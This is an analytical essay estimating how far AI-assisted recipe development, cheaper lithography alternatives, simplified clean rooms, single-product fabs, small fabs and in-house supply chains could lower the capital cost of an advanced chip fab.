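Early trials look the easiest to replace. Identifying one recipe among 33,000 takes about 15 yes-or-no answers, and each trial in the etching game returned six measurements and a picture. So a player who knew exactly how plasma behaves might need only a few trials, where the best human needed dozens. A grade B builder, which still has to experiment, could plausibly cut the number of trials tenfold for a single step like this one.

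Simulation can also replace real trials. According to slides by Lam Research, a real trial costs $1,000 and takes half a day, while a simulated one costs $0.11 and takes eight minutes. The company's researchers ran 240,533 simulations for about $30,000 to train a neural network. The same number of real trials would have cost $240 million. Lam argues that a simulation is valuable for learning even if it doesn't predict results precisely, which seems right for the early stage, when the aim is only to find a promising region.

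Simulators need data from real wafers to be precise enough for the last steps toward a target recipe. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted their simulator to reproduce real etching results, but it matched them only qualitatively. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) is about fitting an etching simulator to a few microscope images of real cross-sections. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* promises memory-chip makers fewer experiments on wafers, but the method relies on a model that someone has already calibrated. An AI with a better theory of plasma would need less wafer data to calibrate its simulator.

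It would still need some experiments, because two chambers with the same settings can behave differently. Settings alone don't fully determine the state of a plasma, according to *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026), so engineers also analyse the light it gives off. Conditions inside the chamber also drift from wafer to wafer. Penkov's agent could not have worked out from theory that the carbon rate in the records was out of date, so someone had to measure it.

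Missing sensors caused trouble in that chamber too. In one run the plasma never lit, and the agent couldn't tell because the software showed it an old reading from the power supply. In another, the operator forgot to load anything to coat, and the machine ran the whole recipe on an empty holder without raising an alarm. Better engineering could prevent such mistakes fairly cheaply, but extra sensors raise the machine's price.

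Interactions between steps are harder to deal with. The etching game covered a single step, and a process with 1,000 steps has almost 500,000 pairs of steps that might affect each other. Most don't, and a good theory would show which ones do. Penkov's agent ran into a simple case when it used a ruthenium rate measured on layers about 1.5 nm thick for a base layer that should have been 19.7 nm thick. The base layer came out at about 13 nm. Yanguas-Gil points out in the review that contamination or low yield in a fab can go undetected for several more steps. Finding such problems means sending wafers through long stretches of the process, which takes far longer than a single trial.

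Some faults are so rare that they only appear when a fab processes many wafers. A 1,000-step process can tolerate each step spoiling roughly one wafer in 6,000. To be 95% sure that a new step meets that limit, an engineer who can only count spoiled wafers would have to run about 18,000 wafers through it without a single failure, since (1 − 1/6,000)^18,000 is about 5%. At $1,000 per wafer, testing that one step would cost $18 million.

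But the same 18,000 wafers can test every step at once, and the fab can sell them. An engineer can also measure how close each wafer comes to failing, and estimate the failure rate from far fewer wafers. That estimate covers only the kinds of failure the engineer has thought of, but AI can at least limit the damage from others by spotting them sooner. In a chipmaking case study, *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* reports that detection time fell from 7.4 hours to 1.2 hours, though it warns that trained models may not recognise faults that were absent from their training data.

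### How much cheaper the fab becomes

Cheaper trials would hardly change the capital cost of a fab. Suppose a 2 nm process has 2,000 steps, half of them use plasma, and each of these needs a new recipe that costs $105,000 to develop. The total is $105 million, or about 0.4% of the price of a $28 billion fab. This leaves out the other steps and the work of integrating all the steps, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than 4% of the price. Recipe development is also a research cost rather than a capital cost, and the owner doesn't have to pay for it again for a second fab.

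Equipment makers recover their research spending through the price of their machines, so some research does add to a fab's capital cost. If every equipment maker spent the same share of its sales on research as ASML, and AI did all of that work at no cost, the machines could sell for 14.4% less and the fab would cost about 11.5% less. Recipe trials are only part of that research, so running fewer of them would save less than this.

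Better recipes could save more than cheaper trials do, because a faster recipe lets a fab buy fewer machines. In Yanguas-Gil's simulations of a process with two fast reactions, o3 chose doses totaling 2.2 seconds per cycle when it started from short doses and 3.2 seconds when it started from long ones. Film growth per cycle was nearly the same, at 97% and 99% of the maximum, respectively. If better recipes let every etching and deposition machine process 30% more wafers, a fab would need 23% fewer of them. Those machines make up 32% to 40% of the fab's price, so it would cost 7% to 9% less. If the equipment makers' research also cost nothing, the combined saving would be about a fifth of the capital cost per wafer start.

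Recipes that raise yield could save even more per working chip. But a fab that already has a high yield has little to gain this way, and a newcomer would need most of the improvement just to catch up.

Recipe development becomes a serious expense only if the rest of the fab gets much cheaper. If another advance cut the price of capacity for 50,000 wafers a month a hundredfold, to $300 million, then $105 million of plasma trials would add about a third to the cost of the first fab. An AI with a small budget would then need cheap experiments, especially if the new fab used untried processes.

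## Whether the most precise machines could be made cheaply

A fab with better recipes would still have to buy most of the same machines, so its capital cost can fall a lot only if those machines get cheaper. ASML's EUV scanner, priced at €237 million, is probably the hardest to make cheaply. The physics of EUV light requires some of the precision behind that price, and no designer can avoid it. The rest of the precision is needed because of how ASML and its suppliers chose to build the machine.

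### What the light demands

Nearly everything absorbs light of 13.5 nm, including air and glass, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. According to Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age*, the mirrors carry up to 100 thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflect at most 70% of the light. Six mirrors project the pattern onto the wafer, others shape the beam beforehand, and the reticle is also a mirror. After ten reflections at 70%, 2.8% of the light remains (0.7¹⁰). A coating that reflected 75% would double that to 5.6%.

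The mirrors also need an extremely accurate shape. Light that reflects off a bump 0.1 nm high travels 0.2 nm less than the light beside it, a difference of 1.5% of its wavelength, and every mirror adds its own errors. A lens surface for 193 nm light, the previous standard, can be about 50 times less accurate and cause the same error relative to the wavelength. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes mirrors up to a metre across that are smooth to within tens of picometres (trillionths of a metre), which is less than the width of an atom. A single mirror takes months to produce, according to Zeiss. During printing, the light warms the mirror and changes its shape, so actuators have to keep correcting the optics.

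The vacuum makes ordinary parts expensive too, because many materials give off traces of gas. Stoeldraijer (2009), presenting an early EUV machine for ASML, described a test chamber for qualifying parts, and special procedures and training for the people who made and handled them, including those at suppliers. A cheap standard cable or glue may well fail the test.

To make the light, the source shoots 50,000 to 60,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma at about 220,000°C, which emits the light. Black, Nguyen and colleagues, in *FELs and the Future of Lithography*, say that producing 500 W of usable light takes about 1 MW of electricity. Most of the energy becomes heat and tin debris. The machine pumps in 600 litres of hydrogen a minute to keep the tin off the nearest mirror, but the mirror still wears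 out. Trumpf, which makes the laser, says its EUV technology took more than 40 years of research (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*).

The last expensive requirement is fast, accurate movement. The machine prints through a narrow slit of light while one stage carries the wafer past it and another carries the reticle the opposite way. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 5 g for the wafer and 15 g for the reticle, with sensors that check the wafer's position 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres. Timing must also be precise, because a wafer moving at half a metre per second travels half a nanometre in a nanosecond. A slow stage could be much simpler, but the machine would print fewer wafers.

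### Counting photons

Light arrives in separate photons, and their number varies randomly from one spot to the next. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, give the standard formulas. The average number of photons on a feature is

*N* = *D* × *A* ÷ *E*

where *D* is the dose (light energy per unit area), *A* is the feature's area and *E* is the energy of one photon. The relative noise is 1/√*N*.

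An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts, or 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. A dose of 40 mJ/cm² delivers 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules to a square 10 nm wide, which has an area of 10⁻¹² cm². That is about 2,700 photons, with noise of 1.9%. At the same dose, 193 nm light would supply 14 times as many photons, because each carries only 6.4 electronvolts.

| Width of square | Dose | Photons | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
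| 10 nm | 40 mJ/cm² | 2,700 | 1.9% |
| 5 nm | 40 mJ/cm² | 680 | 3.8% |
| 5 nm | 160 mJ/cm² | 2,700 | 1.9% |

Halving the width leaves a quarter of the area, so it takes four times the dose to bring the noise back down.

Noise of 2% matters because a chip has billions of features and the resist doesn't absorb every photon. Suppose it absorbs a fifth of them, and a 10 nm hole fails to open if it gets at least 20% less light than average. At 40 mJ/cm², the average hole absorbs about 540 photons and slightly less than one hole in a million fails, so a chip with a billion holes would have around 800 bad ones. Doubling the dose would cut the failure rate to about one in 200 billion. These assumptions are illustrative, but in any such calculation the failure rate drops steeply as the dose rises, which explains why chipmakers want so much light.

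A higher dose needs either more power or more time. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000 W source, up from 600 W, that could raise output from 220 wafers an hour to 330, according to Parameter's *ASML stock EUV light source breakthrough could yield 50 more chips*. Those figures fit a simple model in which each wafer takes 13.6 seconds to expose at 600 W and 2.7 seconds for everything else. At four times the dose and the same power, exposure would take 54.5 seconds and output would fall to 63 wafers an hour. Keeping output at 220 wafers an hour would require a 2,400 W source.

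Shorter wavelengths make the noise worse. Halving the wavelength doubles the energy of each photon, so the same dose contains half as many photons. If the features also shrink by half, the machine needs eight times the dose to keep the noise the same. High-energy photons also knock electrons loose in the resist. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) explains that these electrons travel some distance before they cause the chemical change, which blurs the pattern.

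Photon noise determines how much light must reach the wafer, but not how much energy a machine uses to produce it. Exposing a 300 mm wafer at 30 mJ/cm², the dose at which ASML quoted output in slides published by EUV Litho (2023), takes about 21 joules. At 600 W and 220 wafers an hour, the source emits nearly 10,000 joules per wafer and draws about 20 million joules of electricity. So the scanner uses nearly a million times as much energy as the resist needs. Most of that loss occurs in the tin plasma and the mirrors, and a better design could reduce it.

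### Why a slow machine has to be very cheap

Engineers could build a cheaper scanner by relaxing the requirements on light and movement. But a machine that prints at a tenth of the speed lowers a fab's capital cost only if it costs less than a tenth as much. EUV machines printed ten wafers an hour in 2014, and Peter Kürz of Zeiss said in an interview with World of Photonics that they begin to pay off for chipmakers at 125.

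The Chinese company Langdao lists a tin-plasma light source with an output of just over 15 W on its product page, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, and Langdao's staff think mass production is three to five years away. In the simple model above, a scanner with a 15 W source would print between six and seven wafers an hour, so a fab would need 33 such scanners to replace one of ASML's.

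| Machine | Wafers per hour | Price at which it matches today's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner with 600 W source | 220 | €237 million |
| The same with 1,000 W source | 330 | €356 million |
| Machine that takes five minutes per wafer | 12 | €13 million |
| EUV scanner with 15 W source | 6.6 | €7 million |

The 33 scanners would also need 33 sets of mirrors, which would cost more than €1 billion at the €32 million estimated earlier for one machine's optics. A weak source therefore leaves the expensive parts around it underused.

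A slower, cheaper machine could make sense for a builder that wants only a few chips. If a process has 20 EUV layers, one scanner running nonstop at 220 wafers an hour could support nearly 8,000 wafer starts a month. A builder that needs only 400 a month still has to buy a whole scanner, even though a machine that took five minutes per layer on each wafer would be fast enough. At €50 million, such a machine would be a very bad purchase for TSMC, but it would cut the minimum startup cost by €187 million.

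### Stamps and electron beams

Nanoimprint lithography needs no projection optics. The machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist, hardens the resist, usually with ultraviolet light, and pulls the template away. Because the template sets the shape, neither the wavelength of the light nor the number of photons limits how fine the pattern can be.

The trouble with imprinting is defects. A scanner shrinks the reticle's pattern fourfold, and Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light* points out that any flaws shrink with it. An imprint template must be the same size as the finished pattern, so its flaws print at full size. The template also touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can spoil one print, or damage the template and spoil all the later ones.

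In June 2026 the Chinese start-up Prinano said it had used nanoimprint to make photonic chips, which carry light instead of electric current, and had cut costs by 90%. *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026) reports that Prinano used 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the 12-inch wafers in advanced fabs. Photonic chips also usually have much larger features than processors and far fewer layers to align. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) notes that people disagree about the method's value for large volumes, high yields and other kinds of chips. The claimed 90% reduction is therefore weak evidence about the cost of a 2 nm fab.

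Electron beams can draw finer lines than EUV can print, and they don't need a reticle. But a single beam has to draw the whole pattern bit by bit. At an assumed dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, covering a 300 mm wafer takes 0.07 coulombs of charge, which a beam of 58 nanoamperes would take two weeks to deliver. A higher current would shorten this, but it would also spread the beam, because electrons repel each other.

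Electron-beam machines can use many beams at once. A Russian project has built and tested a multi-cathode source and hopes to cut the exposure from two weeks to five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*. That would take the equivalent of about 4,000 of the original beams, all of which have to hit the right place. As of August 2026, the project hadn't built the full machine. Electrons are also subject to the same counting noise as photons. At the assumed dose, a 10 nm square receives about 620 electrons, with 4% noise. A lower dose would increase the noise, so the machine can't gain much speed that way.

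### X-rays and Substrate's claims

Engineers have known about X-ray lithography for much longer than EUV. MIT researchers used it to make working devices in 1972, and IBM made chips with it in the 1990s. But bright, stable X-ray sources usually required huge particle accelerators, and almost nothing bends or reflects X-rays. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that EUV won because it solved the practical problems of X-ray lithography, but still took 29 years to displace older methods in the most advanced fabs.

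Substrate, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, says it has revived the idea with a new machine. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* reports that the company promises chips at a tenth of the cost of EUV. Patel and colleagues examined each of Substrate's technical claims. They were impressed by its image of randomly placed holes, but its sample lines repeat every 36 nm, while nodes from 2 nm to 1 nm need 20 to 22 nm. Its layers line up to within 1.6 nm, compared with a target of 1.0 to 1.2 nm and about 0.9 nm for ASML's latest machines. Substrate also reports line widths so uniform that typical instruments couldn't confirm the figure.

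Patel and colleagues think a Substrate machine would cost about $40 million, a tenth of the price of ASML's most advanced scanner. Substrate says its wafers will cost half as much as today's, but with the most favourable assumptions, Patel and colleagues calculated a saving of 25% for a 5 nm class process. They expect a similar result at 2 nm.

The saving would probably be modest. Lithography makes up about 20% of a fab's capital cost, so machines at a tenth of the price would cut the total by about 18%. Finer printing also saves some etching and deposition, since today's fabs often split a dense pattern over several rounds of printing.

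Even the 25% may be generous. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, although it says the people who did the technical analysis had no access to confidential information. Reuters could not verify Substrate's images, according to Particle.news' *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise*. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* describes a much harsher report by Fox Chapel Research, which attacks both the technology and the founders' track record. In the best case, SemiAnalysis expects volume production at the end of the decade.

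### Light from a particle accelerator

A free-electron laser would replace only the tin source and leave the rest of the scanner as it is. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons wiggle and give off light. The light in turn sorts the electrons into tight bunches, which then emit in step and make the beam far brighter. Its wavelength is

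*λ* = *λ*ᵤ ÷ (2*γ*²) × (1 + *K*²/2)

where *λ*ᵤ is the distance over which the magnets repeat, *γ* is the electrons' energy as a multiple of their energy at rest, and *K* measures the strength of the magnets. With magnets that repeat every 3 cm and a *K* of 1, light of 13.5 nm requires a *γ* of about 1,290. Doubling the electrons' energy cuts the wavelength to a quarter, so the same machine could in principle supply other wavelengths.

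Black and colleagues work for xLight, a Californian start-up that is developing such a source. They calculate that one accelerator could supply eight scanners with 2,000 W of light each while drawing 4 MW of electricity, whereas eight 500 W tin sources draw 8.8 MW. The accelerator would produce about nine times as much light per watt of electricity. They call the system cost-competitive but give no price.

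Other estimates of the energy saving are lower. TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese news service Cailian Press, by which producing 1 kW of light takes 4.4 MW with a tin source and 0.7 MW with a free-electron laser, a difference of about six times. But the same report gives the efficiency of tin sources as 0.1%, which would mean they need only 1 MW, less than 1.5 times as much as the laser. Any saving on electricity would reduce running costs rather than capital costs.

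The extra light matters more for capital cost. If the simple model still held at 2,000 W, a scanner would print about 530 wafers an hour, and a fab would need only 42% as many scanners. If the same reduction applied to all of the fab's lithography machines, including those that don't use EUV, it would save about 12% of the fab's cost, before counting the cost of the accelerator. The real saving would be smaller. Patel and colleagues expect the speed of the stages and the heating of the mirrors to limit faster scanners, and they consider xLight's source an evolutionary step. A fab would also need a spare accelerator or some other backup, because if an accelerator broke down, every scanner it feeds could stop.

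xLight expects to have a prototype in 2028. ASML isn't waiting for it. In September 2026 the company chose to keep developing tin sources, as Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, reports, and it sees a way to reach 2,000 W with them. Its 1,000 W version fires 100,000 droplets a second and hits each one with three laser pulses, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. Compact accelerators could eventually help xLight's side of the argument. idw's *Speedy electrons for brilliant laser light* (2026) describes a team that used a small laser-driven accelerator and an additional laser pulse to get more energy out of a free-electron laser, but this is still laboratory research.

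### Which limits have held

Engineers have often been wrong about what light can print. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recalls that diffraction seemed to rule out features smaller than the wavelength divided by 2.8, which is 69 nm for 193 nm light. Chipmakers nevertheless used this light for the 45 nm to 22 nm nodes, and later for 14 nm, by lighting the reticle from carefully chosen angles and altering its pattern to correct for blur.

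Markov distinguishes tight limits, which practical machines come close to, from loose ones, which are too far away to constrain anyone much. He thinks tight limits are rare and that engineers usually get past an obstacle by finding the assumption behind it. The diffraction limit, for example, depended on the assumption that the reticle had to look like the pattern on the wafer.

This example is less dramatic than it looks, because node names aren't measurements. For repeating lines printed in a single exposure, the narrowest possible line is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. ASML's best 193 nm machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 36 nm, and nobody has printed finer repeating lines with them in one exposure. Chipmakers got below that by splitting the pattern over several exposures, which takes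 more steps and more machines, and therefore more capital.

The high-NA scanner, ASML's newest type, has a similar history. It raises the numerical aperture for EUV from 0.33 to 0.55 to print finer features. Multilayer mirrors reflect well only over a narrow range of angles, and the wider cone of light would have exceeded that range. ASML solved this by shrinking the pattern by different amounts in the two directions, according to its slides on EUV Litho. Each exposure covers only half the usual area, so the reticle stage has to accelerate about four times as hard and the wafer stage twice as hard. The machine costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

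Photon noise looks like a tight limit on printing a feature with light in one exposure, but a much looser limit on making the feature by any method. For example, a fab can print coarse lines, deposit a thin film on their sides and remove the original lines, which leaves twice as many. The film's thickness sets the width of the new lines, so they can be smoother than anything the scanner printed. A grade B builder might find a cheaper method like this. However, Markov thinks the difficulties of a new technology may be signs of limits that nobody has identified yet. Industry forecasters once assumed that solutions would turn up, and predicted 10 GHz processors at a node that delivered 3 to 4 GHz.

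Better engineering could also shorten the months of work that go into each mirror, although the wavelength would still determine how accurate the mirror must be. Actuators can already correct gradual errors in a mirror's shape, and better software might let them correct larger ones. They can't fix fine roughness, which scatters light, so some very careful polishing would still be needed.

The gains from known improvements can be estimated roughly. An owner of the whole company would pay about €110 million to produce a scanner instead of €237 million to buy one. Adding a 1,000 W source at no extra cost would make the capital cost per unit of capacity 3.2 times lower than today's. A 2,000 W source would make it about five times lower, if the stages and mirrors could keep up. A tenfold reduction would also require halving the production cost to €57 million, which seems plausible for an excellent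 engineer and doesn't require new physics. A hundredfold reduction would require producing the same machine for under €6 million, less than a fifth of what the optics alone seem to cost now. No alternative under development in late 2026 comes close to showing how to do that.

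## Simpler factories and shorter supply chains

Lithography machines make up only about a fifth of a fab's capital cost, so making them cheaper can't collapse that cost on its own. A builder could also simplify the factory around the machines, or build its own machines to avoid paying suppliers' profits. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to simplify the fabs in their Terafab chip project and bring several stages of production together on one site. The project broke ground in Texas in December 2026.

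### Sealing the wafers instead of the building

Fabs already shield wafers from the air of the clean room. The wafers travel in sealed plastic boxes called front-opening unified pods, or FOUPs, which usually hold 25 each. Each pod moves along an overhead rail to a machine and docks against a port. A robot arm then pulls the wafers into a small enclosure with its own filtered air.

In a January 2026 interview, Musk argued that chipmakers should rely on this kind of isolation instead of keeping the whole room so clean, and he promised to eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar inside Tesla's future 2 nm fab. *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers* (Hornbeck, 2026) reports that newer fabs are already experimenting with enclosures around individual machines and with zones of different cleanliness. But Hornbeck expects these methods to shrink clean rooms rather than replace them, because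 tiny particles and small changes in temperature or humidity can still ruin chips.

Even a free building would cut the fab's cost by only about 20%, and Musk's plan would save much less because the machines would still need power, cooling, exhaust, ultrapure water and a floor that doesn't vibrate. Suppose air handling accounts for a third of the cost of building services and is no longer needed, and the structure costs a third less because it doesn't need a level of fans above the machines. The fab would then cost 6.7% less, a saving of $1.9 billion on $28 billion.

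Hornbeck cites an estimate that every square foot of production clean room needs about 50 square feet of supporting infrastructure. Much of that space holds pumps, pipes and electrical equipment that the machines would need even without a clean room, so eliminating the clean room would save less than the ratio might suggest.

Maintenance is probably the biggest difficulty. Technicians regularly open machines to replace worn parts and clean the chambers, and in a clean room hardly any particles get in with the air. The air in an ordinary room would carry many millions of particles per cubic metre, so technicians would have to clean the inside more thoroughly and run more test wafers before restarting production. They could put a portable clean tent around the machine, or swap out a whole module and repair it in a small clean workshop. Robots that don't shed skin or hair might also help. All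 of these would cost money, though perhaps less than cleaning the air of an entire building.

Sealed pods also don't stop particles that form inside a machine when films flake off chamber walls, plasma wears parts away, or moving parts rub against each other. In a sense this helps Musk's case, since a clean room can't stop these particles either. But the machines would still need the same expensive seals, linings and cleaning cycles.

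Small losses elsewhere could easily cancel most or all of a 6.7% saving. If yield fell from 85% to 79%, each working chip would cost as much as before. If machines ran 85% of the time instead of 90%, the fab would need about 6% more of them, which would add nearly 5% to its capital cost.

### One fab, one chip

Musk also wants each fab to make only one product. In posts collected in EVwire's *Tesla Terafab is difficult, but probably not rocket science, says Elon Musk* (2026), he described Terafab as two fabs, each making one chip design. The pods could then move in a straighter line between neighbouring machines. He expects very high output to show quickly which steps the fab can delete or speed up. He plans to redesign any machine that holds up production unless it is already at the limit of physics.

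A steadier flow of wafers lets a fab run its machines harder. A standard approximation from queueing theory, Kingman's formula, gives the average wait at a machine as

wait ≈ *V* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) × *t*

where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy, *t* is the average time it spends on a job and *V* measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. With a *V* of 1 and a machine that is busy 85% of the time, a job waits 5.7 times as long as it takes to process. If a single design halved *V*, the machine could be busy 92% of the time with the same wait. The fab would process 8% more wafers with the same machines, and its capital cost per wafer start would fall by about 7.5%.

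Halving the irregularity is a generous assumption, since much of it comes from breakdowns, which happen regardless of how many designs a fab makes. Memory-chip makers run very large fabs on a handful of designs, and these fabs still cost billions of dollars, so product variety is unlikely to be a major reason fabs are expensive.

A completely straight production line, in which wafers never return to the same machine, would cost more at ordinary volumes. Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month on a process with 20 EUV layers. One scanner running nonstop can expose all 20 layers on about 8,000 wafers a month, so seven scanners are enough if wafers keep returning to the same ones. If every layer has its own scanner, the fab needs 20, and the additional 13 cost about €3.1 billion. All 20 would be fully used only if the fab started about 160,000 wafers a month, so a straight line makes sense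 only for a very large fab.

Deleting steps is the most promising part of the plan. If a fab could drop a tenth of its steps, spread evenly across the process, it would need roughly a tenth fewer machines and less floor space. High volume makes a deletion easier to test. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month would take 11 days to start the 18,000 needed to check a new step by counting failures, although those wafers would then take weeks or months to finish. A grade B builder might also predict which deletions are worth trying. Musk has not yet said how many steps could be deleted, so the size of the saving is unknown.

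### Small fabs

Other engineers want to make fabs much smaller. The entry price falls dramatically, but it can hide a high cost per wafer.

The Minimal Fab, developed by Japan's national research institute AIST, takes the idea of sealed wafers much further than FOUPs do. Its wafers are only half an inch across. Each travels alone in a sealed container between machines about 30 cm wide, and the room around them doesn't need to be clean. The developers aimed for a complete line at around ¥500 million (somewhat over $3 million). A 300 mm wafer has the area of 576 of these wafers, so to match a 2 nm fab's capital cost of $560,000 per monthly wafer start, the line would have to start about 3,400 small wafers a month, or one every 13 minutes. Even at that rate it would be a poor substitute, because its features are about a micrometre wide and a chip of the same area would hold thousands of times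 fewer transistors.

The American company Nanotronics, which makes inspection equipment, has proposed a modular factory called Cubefab. According to Fudzilla, most of it would arrive preassembled in shipping containers, and each fab would take less than a year to build. AI would monitor the production line, so only about 30 staff would be needed, and they wouldn't have to be chip experts. Nanotronics puts the cost of four fabs at under $100 million but doesn't specify the process node or how much they would produce.

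At $100 million, the four Cubefabs together would need to start only about 180 full-size wafers a month to match the 2 nm fab's cost per monthly wafer start. But the whole installation would cost less than half as much as a single EUV scanner, so it must be meant for simpler chips and should be compared with a large fab for the same older node. If such a fab cost $100,000 per monthly wafer start, a purely illustrative figure, the four Cubefabs would have to start 1,000 wafers a month to match it.

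Fab2, formerly Atomic Semi, wants to build a factory that mass-produces small fabs, including their pumps, valves and gas lines. Its co-founders are Jim Keller, who designed processors for AMD, Apple and Tesla, and Sam Zeloof, who made chips with 300 nm features in his parents' garage before they started the company. Fab2 prints its patterns with electron beams. Reyes, in *A Cutting-Edge Chip Fab Costs $28 Billion*, estimates that each fab might cost $2 million to $5 million, based on the size of Fab2's buildings and the prices of used equipment. Fab2 hasn't published a price, yield or node.

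| Small fab | Node | Price | Published output | Full-size wafers a month needed to match a 2 nm fab's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Fab | About 1 micrometre | Just over $3 million (target) | None confirmed | 6 |
| Four Cubefabs | Undisclosed | Under $100 million (claimed) | Undisclosed | Up to 180 |
| Fab2 | Undisclosed | $2–5 million (Reyes's estimate) | Undisclosed | 4–9 |

Fab2's method may be too slow to make four to nine wafers a month. At the electron-beam speed described earlier, one layer of a 300 mm wafer takes two weeks, so a wafer with 20 patterned layers would take 40 weeks. A fab with one such beam would average about 0.11 wafers a month. Even at $2 million, such a fab would cost more than $18 million per monthly wafer start, over 30 times the cost of 2 nm capacity. Fab2's machines are probably faster than this, because coarse patterns tolerate a stronger beam, but they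 would have to be far faster to match the cost of 2 nm capacity.

Reyes argues that Fab2 is really selling speed. By his estimate, five rounds of designing and testing a chip take 15 to 20 months through an ordinary chipmaker and cost $900,000 to $1.25 million, most of it the salaries of three engineers. In a small fab, the same five rounds would take two to four weeks and cost at most $115,000. The comparison favors the small fab because he assumes it makes 180 nm chips while the ordinary chipmaker makes 28 nm chips. He also assumes that the engineers do nothing useful while they wait and that Fab2 meets its target of two to three days per round.

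A small fab could still be useful for experiments, even if it is terrible for production, because a builder with a new process would need quick, cheap trials. But a recipe that works on a small piece of silicon may not work evenly across a 300 mm wafer, so the builder would need to repeat some experiments at full size.

### How suppliers' margins add up

A fab's machines contain parts from suppliers, who buy parts from other suppliers, and each company adds a margin. If a company has production costs *C* and its gross margin is a share *m* of the price, it charges *C* ÷ (1 − *m*). When its customer does the same, the margins multiply. After *k* stages,

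final price ÷ base cost = 1 ÷ (1 − *m*)^*k*

provided that each stage's only production cost is what it buys from the stage before.

For example, suppose three companies each have a gross margin of 40%, and the first spends $100 on a part. It sells the part for $167, the second charges $278 and the third charges $463. Someone who owned all three companies would apparently get a $463 product for $100, a saving of 78%.

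But the second and third companies also pay for labour and equipment, and the owner would still have those costs. If each spends as much on its own work as on the parts it buys, the final price is $1,852. Production costs at the three companies make up $822 of that, so the saving is at most 56%.

Margins also pay for research and administration, which take up about a third of ASML's gross margin. If the same is true of each company in the example, the owner has to pay another $343, for a total of $1,165.

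| Costs the owner still pays | Price ÷ cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The first company's production only | 4.6 | 78% |
| Production at all three companies | 2.3 | 56% |
| Production, research and administration | 1.6 | 37% |

Even 37% is too high for most builders, because specialist suppliers spread their fixed costs over many customers. Suppose a vacuum pump maker spends $50 million a year on research and its own factory. Each pump costs another $20,000 to make and sells for $60,000. A builder that set up the same business for itself would save $40,000 on each pump, so it would have to make 1,250 a year to break even. A fab may well need thousands of pumps when it opens, but it won't need that many every year.

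If AI cut the fixed costs tenfold, the builder would break even at 125 pumps a year. Cheaper engineering therefore makes it more attractive to make parts in-house, even if the parts don't improve. A grade A builder might manage this for ordinary components, although it would still have to pay for the pump factory's machines and building.

### The case for making more in-house

Owning the supply chain can also make the product easier to improve. As Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* explains, changing a chip may require agreement between several companies when different ones handle design, processing and packaging. If one company does all three, its engineers can find out sooner which designs are hard to make. It can also make trade-offs that separate suppliers have little reason to consider, such as buying a slightly more expensive deposition machine to avoid a later cleaning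 step.

SpaceX makes a large share of its rocket parts itself, and it has taken a similar approach to powering its data centres. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company casts its own turbine blades. The newsletter estimates that SpaceX pays between $22.5 billion and $34.5 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. The lower figure is between a fifth and two fifths below the newsletter's estimates for other data-centre companies, but it leaves out equipment that SpaceX acquired through other financing, and the upper figure falls within the range for competitors. Data centres are also much easier to build than fabs.

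But a supplier with many customers sees far more failures than any one fab does, and it can use what it learns to improve the next machine. A builder can also switch suppliers if a part disappoints, whereas it may be stuck with a bad machine of its own. ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers, and a newcomer that replaced them all would also have to become good at thousands of different trades. Lee would expect much of the knowledge in those trades to be unwritten. This might be less of a burden for AI systems that can copy skills from one instance to another than for a human company, but they would still have to acquire the skills first.

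Owning the machine makers, sealing the wafers and making a single design would together cut the capital cost of a fab roughly in half. Machines are now 80% of that cost, so at 46.5% of their present price they would come to 37% of what the whole fab costs today. The cheaper building adds about 13%, for a total of 51%, and an 8% gain in output reduces this to 47% per wafer start. If the builder also owned the machine makers' suppliers, and a quarter of the machines' production cost turned out to be those suppliers' profit, the cost per wafer start would fall to 38% of today's.

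That is about a 2.6-fold reduction, and it assumes that every saving works without lowering yield or requiring research spending. A tenfold reduction would need machines that are much cheaper to produce, or a process with far fewer steps.

### What Terafab's budget covers

Terafab shows how hard it is to judge such savings from a headline figure. In March 2026 Musk announced plans for two chip factories in Austin, and early reports put the cost at $20 billion to $25 billion. The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk’s Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026) still used the higher figure when Intel joined in April.

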